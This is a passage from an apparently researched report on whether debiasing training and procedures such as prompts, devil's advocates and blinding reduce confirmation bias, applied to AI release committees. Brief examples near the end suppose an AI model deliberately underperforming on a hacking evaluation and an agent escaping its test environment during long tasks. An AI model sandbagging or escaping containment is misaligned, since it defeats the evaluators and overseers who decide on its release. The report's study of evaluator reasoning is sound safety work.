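| Causes | 4.5, 2.3, 3.4 | 4.3, 4.3, 5.0 | 0.97 |
| Extreme results | 4.8, 2.0, 3.2 | 4.8, 4.9, 4.3 | 0.64 |
| Unrecoverable costs | 4.8, 1.5, 1.9 | 5.6, 5.4, 4.2 | 1.32 |
| Alternatives | 5.5, 2.4, 2.3 | 5.3, 5.5, 5.0 | 1.52 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 | 0.36 |

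Bishop and colleagues give effects of 0.83 to 1.06 for the first four rules, but those figures combine all three tests. The last column compares only the answers after 16 months, so it shows whether the training lasted. In that column, the effect is below 0.8 for extreme results and above 0.8 for the other three rules.

The course did not significantly reduce the gambler's fallacy, but there was little room for improvement because most students rejected the weak argument before the course began.

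The follow-up is weaker evidence than its effect sizes suggest. Only a quarter of the trained students took part. If the others had forgotten everything, the average benefit across all trained students would be about a quarter of what the table shows. Students also chose their own courses. The two groups gave similar answers at the start, so their choice can't easily explain why only one group improved so much during the semester, but people who sign up for critical thinking may be unusually willing to learn it. Each test had only one question per rule, and the new questions kept the old format, which may have reminded students of the course.

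Bishop and colleagues included two good arguments to check whether the course had simply made students doubt everything. At the end of the semester, trained students rated these only slightly lower than untrained students did (4.0 against 4.2, and 5.9 against 6.1). A similar check would be worth including in a trial for AI staff. Without one, a course on confirmation bias could appear to work when it had only made people distrust any evidence for their own view, so that an evaluator would dismiss a strong safety test as readily as a weak one.

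Bishop and colleagues did not test for confirmation bias, though some of their training is closely related to it. They point out that students who miss the rule about causes might rely on ideology to decide whether the death penalty works. Students who applied the rule whether or not they liked the conclusion would avoid this. But the test arguments were about topics such as the crime rate in Moldova, on which few American students have strong feelings, so the study doesn't show that students would apply the rule when it counted against their own views.

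### Lasting and carrying over

For training to improve a release decision, its effect has to last until the decision and carry over to a problem that looks nothing like the exercises. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for studies of retention or transfer. They required retention studies to test people at least two weeks after training. Transfer studies had to measure people's behaviour without their knowledge, in realistic conditions outside the training, rather than just ask new questions. Bishop and colleagues' follow-up would meet the retention requirement but not the transfer requirement.

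Only 12 studies qualified for the review by Korteling and colleagues. All of them examined whether the effects of training lasted. Those that used games mostly tested this over eight to twelve weeks, and most found that the effects did last. One study examined whether training transferred to other situations and found some sign that it did. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life. Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, and they overlapped heavily in method and in the biases they covered, so they provide less independent support than 11 unrelated studies would.

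Several trials tested whether training games reduce confirmation bias. In studies of a game called MACBETH, players were still less prone to the bias eight weeks later. In a trial by Clegg and colleagues, a different game reduced confirmation bias both immediately and after eight weeks, while a professionally made video had no effect on it. Playing that game a second time, seven to ten days after the first, made no immediate difference to confirmation bias but reduced it further at eight weeks. A company that tested its staff only on the day of the second session would therefore have missed the benefit.

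It is easier for training to have a lasting effect than to make people notice bias without a prompt. Someone who takes a bias test two months after a bias course knows what the test is about and can look for the bias that each question is designed to elicit. A release committee gets no warning that an agenda item might elicit the same bias. The harder cases in Bishop and colleagues' course were meant to teach students to notice for themselves when a rule applied, but those students knew that they were in a critical thinking class.

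### Why single trials report more than the pooled average

Part of the gap between the effect of 1.09 for an hour's game and the pooled average of 0.26 comes from how researchers calculated them. The pooled figure compares trained people with control groups. The game's figure compares players' results before and after the game, so it includes any gains from practice, and its denominator may also be smaller. After two months, the game's advantage over the video was only about 0.3, which is much closer to the pooled average. This doesn't estimate the game's effect against no training, because the video may have helped a little.

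The programmes also differ in intensity. A semester of mixed practice ought to achieve more than a single lesson, and feedback seems to matter more than explanation. Training time alone does not predict results well, because people who played one level of the first game did about as well as people who played all three.

Training looks more effective when the tests resemble it. Bishop and colleagues used the same format throughout and repeated the initial questions at the end of the semester. The first *Missing* game helped people solve unfamiliar problems, but these were still short puzzles about testing a hypothesis, given right after an hour of instruction on how to test one. Training also looks more effective when people are tested soon afterwards. The effect at the first test after training was nearly twice what remained two months later.

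Selective publication can also make training look more effective than it is. Suppose a type of training has a true effect of 0.1, and many teams each test it on 50 trained and 50 untrained people. By chance, their results will typically miss the true effect by about 0.2. Only results of about 0.4 or more will be statistically significant in favour of training, and about 7% of the teams will get one. If journals publish only those, the published average will be about 0.48, nearly five times the true effect, even though no team did anything wrong. Bishop and colleagues estimate that successful debiasing studies usually report effects of around 0.5, mostly measured within a few weeks. Some of those effects are probably real, but the average across successful studies would be much the same if many of them were not.

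Suppose half of a company's untrained reviewers would accept a weak test as proof that a model is safe. If training shifts the whole group by 0.26 standard deviations, about 40% of the reviewers will still accept it. A company that relied on the game's figure of 1.09 would expect only 14% to do so, and might decide that it no longer needed anyone to check the reviewers' work.

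## Training tested on professionals and in unannounced decisions

The trials described so far mostly tested students and paid volunteers, who usually knew they were taking a bias test. Two studies each address one of these limitations. Sellier and colleagues gave business students a decision without telling them it was related to their training. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues report on training people who assess risks for a government (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, 2025). Neither study tested professionals on a decision they didn't know was a test.

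### The Carter Racing case

The students' decision came from "Carter Racing", a business-school exercise that Brittain and Sitkin modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in the cold. All seven people on board died. The evening before the launch, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold weather weakened the seals. They looked at earlier flights with seal damage and found both warm and cool days among them, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that they should also have looked at the flights without damage.

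| Temperature of the seals | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17°C or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 19°C or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Someone who considers only the flights with damage sees no clear pattern, because four were cool and three were warm. Adding the undamaged flights shows that every cool flight had damage. The planned launch was much colder than any of them.

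In Carter Racing, each student leads a motor-racing team whose engines have failed in some past races, and has to decide on a cold day whether to race. An engine failure would be expensive, but withdrawing has a large and certain cost. The story and the payoffs make racing look like the better choice as long as a failure is unlikely. One graph shows past engine failures by temperature, and another shows races without a failure by temperature, on a different vertical scale. Students can learn little from either graph alone, but if they compare the two, they can see that the engine is almost certain to fail at the temperature recorded just before the start, so the right decision is to withdraw.

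Sellier and colleagues count the choice to race as confirmation bias. On their account, a student who expects to race finds nothing decisive in the first graph and stops looking. But a student who favours neither choice could also misread the scales or not think to combine the graphs. Like Wason's card task, the case partly measures whether people look for the informative evidence rather than whether they protect a belief.

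The exercise also leaves out the disagreement before the 1986 launch, when managers at the company that made the boosters overruled their engineers' advice not to launch in the cold. Each student decides alone, so the exercise can't show whether training would make a manager more willing to listen to such advice.

### Fewer trained students chose to race

All but two of 318 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up for free training that the school said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". The training was 80 to 100 minutes of the detective game *Missing*. One of their regular courses included the racing case, renamed so that nobody could look up the solution. Different staff ran the course and the training, and nobody mentioned a connection. Some students played the game before they met the case, while the others played it afterwards and served as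 the untrained comparison. Sellier and colleagues excluded 26 students who weren't certain that the case was new to them, which left 290.

Of the 108 untrained students, 78 (72.2%) chose to race, compared with 107 of the 182 trained students (58.8%). The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or about one better decision for every 7.5 people trained. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 24 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from one better decision for every four people trained to one for every 40 or so.

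The fall of 13.4 percentage points is 19% of the untrained students' rate of 72.2%. The abstract by Sellier and colleagues, first printed in 2019, gave the relative fall as 29%. The journal has since corrected the abstract to 19%, but the old figure still appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a summary for general readers, and in an article by the researchers themselves, Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Rewiring decision-making*. A company that applied the 29% figure to the untrained students' rate would expect about one better decision for every five people trained.

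The result is equivalent to an effect size of about 0.35, which is close to the pooled average of 0.26 for educational trials and much smaller than the before-after figure of 1.09 for the same game in the laboratory. An effect of this size on an unannounced decision is still encouraging, because many psychologists had expected none. Daniel Kahneman, who helped found the study of cognitive biases, argued that people forget the rules when nothing reminds them to apply them.

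### Whether the training caused the difference

Students in the study by Sellier and colleagues chose their own training session from those offered over 20 days, rather than being assigned at random, and the session date determined whether they had played the game before the case. Students who chose earlier sessions might have been more organised, more curious or less busy, and any of these could have helped them with the case. The untrained group also included 22 students who signed up but never came to a session, though leaving them out did not change the result substantially.

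Some evidence suggests that the groups differed. After the case, students took a three-question reflection test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Trained students averaged 2.44 correct answers and untrained students 2.18, a statistically significant difference. The trained students may have been more reflective from the start, or the game may have made them so. However, reflection scores, grades and business-school entrance exam scores did not predict who chose to race. The effect of training remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these measures, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain it. A difference they didn't measure, such as how carefully students prepare for class, could still explain it.

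A further check compared only students who played the game shortly before or after the case. These students had chosen nearly the same dates, so they should differ less in other ways.

| Students compared | Number | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 290 | 72% | 59% | 13 |
| Played within 3 days of the case | 94 | 73% | 48% | 25 |
| Played within 2 days | 75 | 76% | 48% | 28 |
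| Played within 1 day | 50 | 86% | 50% | 36 |

The difference grew as the dates got closer, whereas it should have shrunk if early booking explained the effect. This is the best evidence that the training itself helped, but it is weaker than three separate confirmations because each row includes the students in the row below it. The published statistics imply that the bottom row includes only 14 untrained students, 12 of whom raced. If three of those 12 had withdrawn, the difference in that row would have been 14 points.

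The students in the three lower rows had also finished their training at most three days before the case. A company would want to know whether the effect lasts for months, and the study's evidence on that is much weaker. Of the trained students, 125 met the case within 11 days of training and 57 met it after 43 to 52 days. In the first group 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% in the second. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that the effect had not faded. But the students with the long gap were only 9 percentage points less likely to race than the untrained students, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the results are compatible both with an effect that lasted in full and with one that had disappeared.

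Another problem is that these 57 students are compared almost entirely with students from other classes, and perhaps other degree programmes, who may have approached the case differently for reasons unrelated to the game. All the training sessions took place within 20 days, so a student who met the case at least 43 days after playing must have been in a class that took it after the sessions had ended. The only untrained students in that class would be those who had missed the training.

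### How the trained students reasoned

The students also wrote down their reasons. Two coders who did not know which students had been trained sorted these into arguments for racing, arguments against it and neutral statements. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 arguments for racing, compared with 2.07 among untrained students. They gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Sellier and colleagues conclude that the training worked by reducing one-sided testing of the hypothesis, though they warn that students may have written their reasons to fit a decision they had already made.

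Someone who has decided to withdraw will naturally list fewer reasons for racing, whatever led her to withdraw. The arguments students listed predicted their decisions almost perfectly, as one would expect if they were justifying a choice they had already made. If trained students had found the pattern in the graphs, they might have written more about temperature, but they did not. The amount written about temperature is a crude measure, because a student who feared the cold and one who dismissed it get the same score. Still, the written answers do not clearly show that trained students compared the two graphs more often.

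The training might instead have made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, and a cautious person would tend to withdraw whether or not they looked at the second graph. When Sellier and colleagues adjusted for confidence to test this explanation, the effect of training remained but was only just statistically significant. But confidence is a poor measure of caution, since a person can be very confident that withdrawing is the safer choice.

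A better test would use two versions of the case, one with graphs showing that the engine will fail and one with graphs showing that it will hold. If training reduced bias, students should withdraw more often only in the first version, but if it merely made them cautious, they would withdraw more often in both. At an AI developer, reviewers who had learned to examine evidence fairly would stop more of the dangerous releases, but those who had become cautious would stop more releases of every kind, which the company could achieve without training by raising its threshold for release.

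### National risk analysts

Many governments periodically assess how likely and how harmful the main dangers to their country are, such as floods, pandemics and terrorism. In autumn 2022, experts who had worked on such an assessment for a European country, whose name is confidential, met for its closing conference. Heerma van Voss and colleagues recruited 71 of them, and the 56 who gave usable answers made up more than half of the country's analysts who do this work. Several of the other recruits could attend only one half of the session because of work. For comparison, the researchers gave the same training to master's students on risk-related courses, 116 of whom gave usable answers.

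On average, the analysts were 43 years old, had 19 years of work experience and spent about a quarter of their working time on risk analysis. They came from government, universities and private institutes. This background makes them the closest match in the training trials for people who review AI systems, although many were specialists in a subject such as floods and not full-time risk assessors.

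The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute scripted lecture on cognitive biases and, after a break, worked through the Carter Racing case together. Before and after the training, they solved versions of Wason's card task and Tschirgi's cause-finding task, some about everyday matters and some about national risks. The analysts' study reversed the arrangement used by Sellier and colleagues, who had taught with puzzles like these and tested with Carter Racing. Its participants could not improve just by remembering solutions from the case.

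The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, both on questions about national risks and on everyday ones. The researchers had expected an advantage only on the risk questions, because earlier work suggested that expertise seldom helps outside its own field. The advantage remained after they adjusted for age, education, work experience, English and previous knowledge of cognitive biases. But a ministry had picked the analysts, and it may have picked people who already reasoned well, so the result doesn't show that working as an analyst reduces bias.

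Both groups improved by similar amounts after the training. The researchers had expected the analysts to improve less on the risk questions because they had less bias to begin with. Even on the set of questions where each group did best after training, analysts still gave the biased answer about 35% of the time and students about 45%.

### Why the analysts' improvement is hard to interpret

Everyone in the study received the training, so there was no untrained group to measure how much people improve just from taking a second test. The published statistics imply a before-after effect size of about 0.35 for the two groups combined. The untrained group in Yoon and colleagues' experiment improved by 0.38 on other biases. Practice could therefore explain all of the analysts' improvement, or very little of it if practice helps less with confirmation bias.

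Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave half of the participants one set of questions first and half the other, so the scores didn't fall merely because the second test was easier. But participants took the second test directly after the training, when they knew what the researchers hoped to see and still had the lecture in mind. The study doesn't show whether their scores were still lower a week later.

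The tests were also imprecise. A test's reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how consistently its questions measure the same thing. For national risks, reliability was 0.67 on the cause-finding questions and 0.52 on the card questions. At 0.52, about half of the variation between people's scores is noise. Random noise mostly cancels out in a group average, so the tests can still show that a group improved, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular analyst is biased.

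People's confirmation bias on everyday questions correlated only weakly with their bias on risk questions (0.19), which casts more doubt on the idea that some people are biased across all subjects. Noise lowers such correlations, but this one is low enough to suggest that someone who tests a claim about a cake badly may test a claim about a flood quite well. An AI developer therefore couldn't safely assume that an evaluator who passes a general bias test will judge a model's test results fairly.

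The researchers also report that people who started with more bias improved more, as they had predicted. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the training did nothing. A person's first score reflects her usual level of bias and luck, and people with very high bias scores have usually been unlucky. Their luck tends to be more ordinary on the second test, so their scores fall. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.57. Suppose an analyst scored 0.20 above average on the first test. If scores were equally spread out both times, we would expect her to score only about 0.57 × 0.20 = 0.11 above average on the second. She would appear to have improved by 0.09 more than the average participant without having learned anything extra.

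Regression to the mean can't explain the fall in the overall average, because the researchers did not select people for having high scores. It undermines only the claim that training helps the most biased people most. If a company sent the staff with the worst bias scores on a course, regression to the mean would improve their scores even if the course had no effect.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked participants how biased they thought they were compared with other people. Analysts and students both rated themselves as less biased than average. The size of this "bias blind spot" was unrelated to how much confirmation bias people showed, before or after the training, and people whose blind spot shrank were no more likely to have become less biased. Organisations therefore can't use people's ratings of their own bias to identify who needs training or to show that a course worked.

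### Forecasters

Research on training for forecasters avoids two weaknesses of the studies above, because researchers assigned the training at random and scored the forecasts against what later happened. *Developing expert political judgment* (Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, 2016) reports on four years of tournaments funded by US intelligence, in which volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events. Some volunteers took a course of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to review their past mistakes.

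The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who typically misses by 40 percentage points scores 0.4² = 0.16. A 10% improvement lowers that to 0.144, which corresponds to a typical miss of 38 points. The gain per forecast is small, but it came from less than an hour of training and appeared in questions that forecasters answered over many months.

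Forecasters can't improve their Brier scores by becoming generally more cautious, because the score penalises probabilities that are too high as well as those that are too low. General caution therefore can't explain the improvement in the tournaments, though it could explain the result in the racing case. However, the course covered several skills, and Chang and colleagues did not measure confirmation bias. Forecasters may have improved because they paid more attention to how often similar events happen, while still favouring evidence for their own views.

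The forecasters had also volunteered for a forecasting contest and had no influence over the events they forecast. A launch manager who estimates the chance of an incident has some influence over it, and she may have to defend her estimate to people who want a low number. But a developer could score its staff the same way if they recorded probabilities for outcomes that will become known, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month.

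### Doctors

Doctors, like AI evaluators, interpret test results that could fit more than one explanation, and a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may overlook signs of another disease. In *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, a review that had not yet passed peer review, Tung and Melchiorre (2022) found 17 studies of attempts to reduce biases in diagnosis. Eight reported better diagnostic accuracy, five reported no improvement, and four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases.

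Poor research doesn't seem to explain the successes. Five of the seven studies that Tung and Melchiorre rated as good reported success, compared with one of the four they rated as poor. But these counts don't show how large the effects were, and a small study can miss a real effect. Only three of the 17 studies targeted confirmation bias specifically.

The results also provide little evidence about experienced doctors at work. Of the 1,530 participants, only 30 were fully qualified senior doctors, while more than half were medical students. Most studies used written descriptions of patients. None examined diagnoses in an actual clinic or followed participants over the long term. Medical educators were trying to teach doctors about cognitive bias before AI developers began releasing chatbots, but medicine still lacks the kind of trial a developer would need.

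One of the more promising approaches taught almost nothing about how to reason. In a study by Mamede and colleagues (2020), doctors practised distinguishing diseases that look alike, which made them less likely to choose a diagnosis only because it came easily to mind. Such doctors have learned which findings are much more likely with one disease than with another (in Bayes' rule, findings with a likelihood ratio far from 1). Tung and Melchiorre suggest that teaching people how to reason may matter less than teaching them the subject.

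AI evaluators could practise something similar. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the ability, may have received a bad prompt, or may be deliberately underperforming. An evaluator who has seen many examples of each is more likely to tell them apart than one who has only learned to "consider the alternative". But AI evaluators have far fewer cases with known answers than doctors, who can learn from millions of patients whose disease eventually became clear. The signs may also change from one model to the next.

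### Who has repeated the results

The favourable studies of confirmation bias training come largely from the same people. Carey Morewedge and Irene Scopelliti worked on the original trial of the game, the racing study, the experiments on watching someone play and the study of analysts. Haewon Yoon worked on all of these except the racing study. In the study of analysts, Bas Heerma van Voss had the idea and ran the sessions with a colleague, but Yoon and Scopelliti analysed the data, and the questions came from the earlier trials. If the group's tests have a flaw, such as treating a reasonable answer to the cake problem as biased, it would affect several of the studies. The overlap is no reason to suspect misconduct, because researchers who develop a training method usually test it first, and this group has put the data from the racing study online.

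Other teams have found that games can reduce confirmation bias on laboratory tests. Korteling and colleagues describe several of these experiments, mostly with the game MACBETH, and the results don't entirely agree. In one paper, a training video reduced the bias somewhat, and no version of the game was clearly better. In a later paper, the game reduced the bias but the video did not. People in the later study who played alone also improved more on confirmation bias than those who played a multi-player version, so a committee may not learn best by training together.

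None of those experiments repeated the unannounced decision. The racing study is the only test of transfer that Korteling and colleagues found. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 article that their findings rest on a single field experiment and need repeating. Other researchers would struggle to repeat the experiment exactly, because the game is proprietary and is not included with the published data.

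A repeat of the study would also need more people. If the true effect were 13.4 points, as in the original study, a repeat with the same number of participants would have about a two in three chance of a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, researchers would need roughly 190 trained and 190 untrained people. If the true effect were half as large, they would need about four times as many. Few AI developers have that many people who decide on releases, so a trial would have to combine several companies or include a wider group of staff. Researchers should also publish their analysis plan in advance, as Heerma van Voss and colleagues did and Sellier and colleagues did not.

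### What would carry over to a release committee

The racing case resembles a release decision in several ways. The choice is between going ahead and stopping, and stopping guarantees a loss while going ahead risks a much larger one. The relevant evidence may also be split between two places, as in this hypothetical example. A developer reviews eight occasions on which an AI agent left its test environment, four during short tasks and four during long ones. The agent had attempted 400 short tasks and only ten long ones, so it escaped in 1% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. The eight escapes alone would suggest that task length makes no difference. The committee can only learn that the rates differ by asking about the runs in which the agent did not escape, and it should be very worried if customers will mostly give the agent long tasks.

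Training people to ask for those runs could plausibly help, and the results from national risk analysts give some reason to think that experienced staff still have something to learn. The racing study suggests that people can apply such training without being prompted, at least within a few days. A developer might get more from a short session just before an important review than from an annual course, though nobody has compared the two.

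Release decisions also differ from these studies in other ways. The students received all the relevant data on two sheets and only had to combine them, while a committee may have to order a test that nobody has run. The students made one decision about an imaginary car. They had no colleagues waiting for the answer, and they had not spent a year building the engine or announced the race date. No trial has examined whether training still helps people who have publicly taken a position.

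A committee also decides as a group, so the effect of training depends on how the group reaches its decision. Suppose five people consider the racing case, each as likely to choose wrongly as a student in the study, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often the group would choose wrongly by majority vote, and how often it would do so if a single member who saw the danger could convince the others.

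| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 72% | 59% |
| Five people, majority vote | 86% | 66% |
| Five people, one of whom can convince the rest | 20% | 7% |

Voting makes a wrong choice more likely because most individuals choose wrongly, even after training. The figures in the bottom row are too optimistic, since colleagues tend to share blind spots, and some students who withdrew may have been cautious without finding the pattern that would persuade others. But the rows differ much more than the columns do. An untrained committee that lets one member show it both graphs would choose wrongly far less often than a trained committee that only counts votes.

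## Changing the decision procedure instead of training people

An organisation can also change how its people reach decisions instead of training them. It can control which evidence reviewers see, make them answer certain questions in writing, or assign someone to object. The committee that let one member persuade the rest was hypothetical, but trials of real procedures have had mixed results. Asking students a single well-chosen question reduced their bias, while an elaborate method popular with intelligence agencies did not make analysts noticeably more accurate.

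### Which decisions suit which approach

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on reducing bias and distinguishes two approaches. "Debiasing" uses training, warnings or feedback to improve people's thinking. "Choice architecture" changes how people encounter the options or the information, for example by making the better option the default, so that they choose well without extra effort. Thirty-two of the experiments tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and six combined them, but none compared one approach with the other.

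Their advice on when to use each approach is therefore a set of proposals, based on the kinds of decision for which researchers have tried that approach. The last column of the table applies these proposals to the release of a new AI model.

| Feature of the decision | Training fits better if | Choice architecture fits better if | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | People are still gathering and judging evidence | Someone has already identified the best option | Training |
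| Uncertainty | Conditions change and knowledge is incomplete | Conditions are stable and predictable | Training |
| Complexity | The decision is unusual and has many parts | The decision is routine and simple | Training |
| Goals | People disagree about what counts as a good outcome | People share a standard | Depends on the company |
| Trust in whoever designs the measure | Low | High | Depends on the company |
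| Staff turnover | Low | High | Depends on the company |
| Time and attention | Plentiful | Scarce | Choice architecture, if the launch is close |

The first three rows all favour training because choice architecture usually requires someone who already knows which option is better, and a release committee meets to find that out. A company could still make "don't release" the default because a wrong release would do more harm than a delay. People who want to launch would then have to make the case for it, but the default wouldn't make anyone read the evidence more fairly.

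However, choice architecture is only one kind of procedural measure, and some versions of it don't require knowing the right answer in advance. Fasolo and colleagues describe an experiment by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman in which recruiters who compared job candidates side by side paid more attention to performance and less to gender than recruiters who saw one candidate at a time. An AI developer could similarly have graders compare transcripts from its own model and a competitor's side by side, with the models' names removed.

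The review has no category for appointing a devil's advocate or hiding information from an examiner, so it doesn't show that training is better than those procedures. Fasolo and colleagues also left out accountability (having to justify a decision to others) because it can reduce some biases and worsen others. Only two of the 100 experiments studied groups. One of the reviewers, Irene Scopelliti, also worked on several of the main training trials.

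### Asking about the opposite result

Five years after the death-penalty experiment, two of its researchers tried to remove the bias they had found. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 people in total. In the first, students again read two conflicting studies of the death penalty. The researchers told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The question reduced the tendency to find fault with unwelcome evidence and worked better than the instruction to be fair.

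In the second experiment, participants chose questions to check whether a stranger had a particular personality type. The researchers drew some participants' attention to the opposite type before they chose, and these participants selected fewer questions that presupposed the type they were checking for. Asking people to be fair again helped less.

Most people who judge evidence unfairly think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Asking them whether they would have judged the evidence the same way if it had shown the opposite result gives them a specific task. This also fits the finding by Perkins and colleagues that people can give reasons for the other side when asked. Training has to get people to ask themselves the question, but an organisation can instead put it on a form that they fill in for every decision. A release committee's form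 might include the question "If this test had shown that the model can carry out the attack, would we have accepted the test as sound?"

Fasolo and colleagues count this technique as training because it works by changing how people think. But an organisation that prints the question on a form has changed its procedure, and its staff don't have to remember what a course taught them. Fasolo and colleagues also cite similar exercises in more realistic settings. In one by Jane Kennedy, people acting as auditors explained in writing why a sales forecast might be wrong before they judged it. In another, by Laura Kray and Adam Galinsky, groups looked for more evidence against their own view after reading a story that prompted them to think about how events could have turned out differently.

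The students in the 1984 experiments answered the question in one session, with nothing at stake. An evaluator who sees it on her fiftieth form may write "yes" without thinking, and these experiments can't show how soon that would happen.

### Listing rival hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried a more elaborate procedure called "analysis of competing hypotheses". Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She sets aside items that don't distinguish the hypotheses. Then she picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others. Finally, she checks how far her conclusion depends on her assumptions and lists future observations that would change it. American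 and British government handbooks recommend the method.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose 25 to take a half-day course in the method and then use it, while the other 25 took the course after the experiment. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke.

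| What analysts did | Taught the method | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact distinguishes the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion depends on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

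The method made analysts more thorough in several ways, but they were about as likely to be wrong as without it. One reason may be that it has no step for prior probabilities, which are how likely each answer is before considering the evidence. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, which made up 30% of the population. After all the evidence, there was a 46% chance that the man was Conda. The Acanda tribe made up 5% of the population and ended at 8%. Dividing each final probability by the tribe's share of the population shows how strongly the evidence alone favoured that tribe. The result is about 1.5 for the Conda (46/30) and 1.6 for the Acanda (8/5). Someone who ignored the population shares would therefore find it hard to choose between the two tribes, even though the Conda were much more likely.

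An AI evaluator could make the same mistake. She might list three explanations for a model's failure on a hacking task, find that two fit the transcript equally well, and treat those two as equally likely, although one of them accounts for most such failures.

Analysts also didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 chose a tribe by counting just the evidence against each one, as the method requires. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which is a better rule because evidence for a hypothesis also changes its probability. Only one analyst scored the evidence consistently, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

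The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, because the difference of about 3 percentage points in correct answers has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. It also partly compared an elaborate procedure with a simple one, because the untaught group was told to consider all the hypotheses, name the most informative facts and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. Only four of the 20 untaught analysts whose approach the researchers could classify showed the bias that the method is meant to correct, by relying solely on supporting evidence.

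Other results are no more encouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that, in the same experiment, analysts who used the method gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities for the four tribes than analysts who did not. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), law students had to gather evidence about a suspect. Students with and without the method both preferred questions that might clear him, so there was little bias to remove. Those who had learned the method also failed to apply it properly.

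### Appointing someone to disagree

Disagreement within a group may reduce confirmation bias more than a table of hypotheses does. Dhami and colleagues describe a small study by Convertino and colleagues in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of Heuer's method. Every group showed confirmation bias, but the bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar pattern among managers.

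A committee with no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent. It compared groups in which someone sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue it. The other members knew the devil's advocate's real opinion in some groups but not in others. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the devil's advocates, including one who was known to believe what she had been told to argue. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for their original view.

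A likely explanation is that people don't feel they have to answer an objection if the person raising it is only playing a part. A sincere dissenter takes a social risk by disagreeing and won't stop when her turn is over. But the researchers measured the ideas people had, and an objection can help in other ways. If a devil's advocate on a release committee points out that nobody tested the model with internet access, the objection is just as good whether or not she believes the model is dangerous.

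For an AI developer, the results suggest finding out who already has doubts before appointing a devil's advocate. Members could write down their estimates separately before the meeting, and the chair could ask whoever is most worried to speak first. But real dissent isn't enough if the people who disagree can't affect the outcome, as OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update showed.

### Keeping irrelevant information from examiners

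Information can't bias people who never see it, so withholding it is attractive in forensic science, where examiners often know what the police suspect. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave five experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said that the prints didn't match, one said that he couldn't tell, and one stood by his original answer.

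Dror and Greg Hampikian came closer to testing the remedy in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011). In a real rape case, analysts concluded that a man's DNA might be in a mixed sample, knowing that another suspect had implicated him. The researchers gave the same data, without that information, to 17 analysts at another laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the two laboratories may have had different standards, but the difference in their conclusions is too large to dismiss easily.

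AI developers could apply the idea to the people who grade transcripts. A grader deciding whether a model tried to deceive a user doesn't need to know the launch date, which company made the model, or what the previous grader concluded. But whoever decides what is irrelevant can also hide something important. Before the Hugging Face breach, different groups at OpenAI saw different warning signs, and nobody put them together in time. A sensible division would be to withhold context from the people who grade single items and give all of it to the people who combine the results.

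### Challenging a safety case

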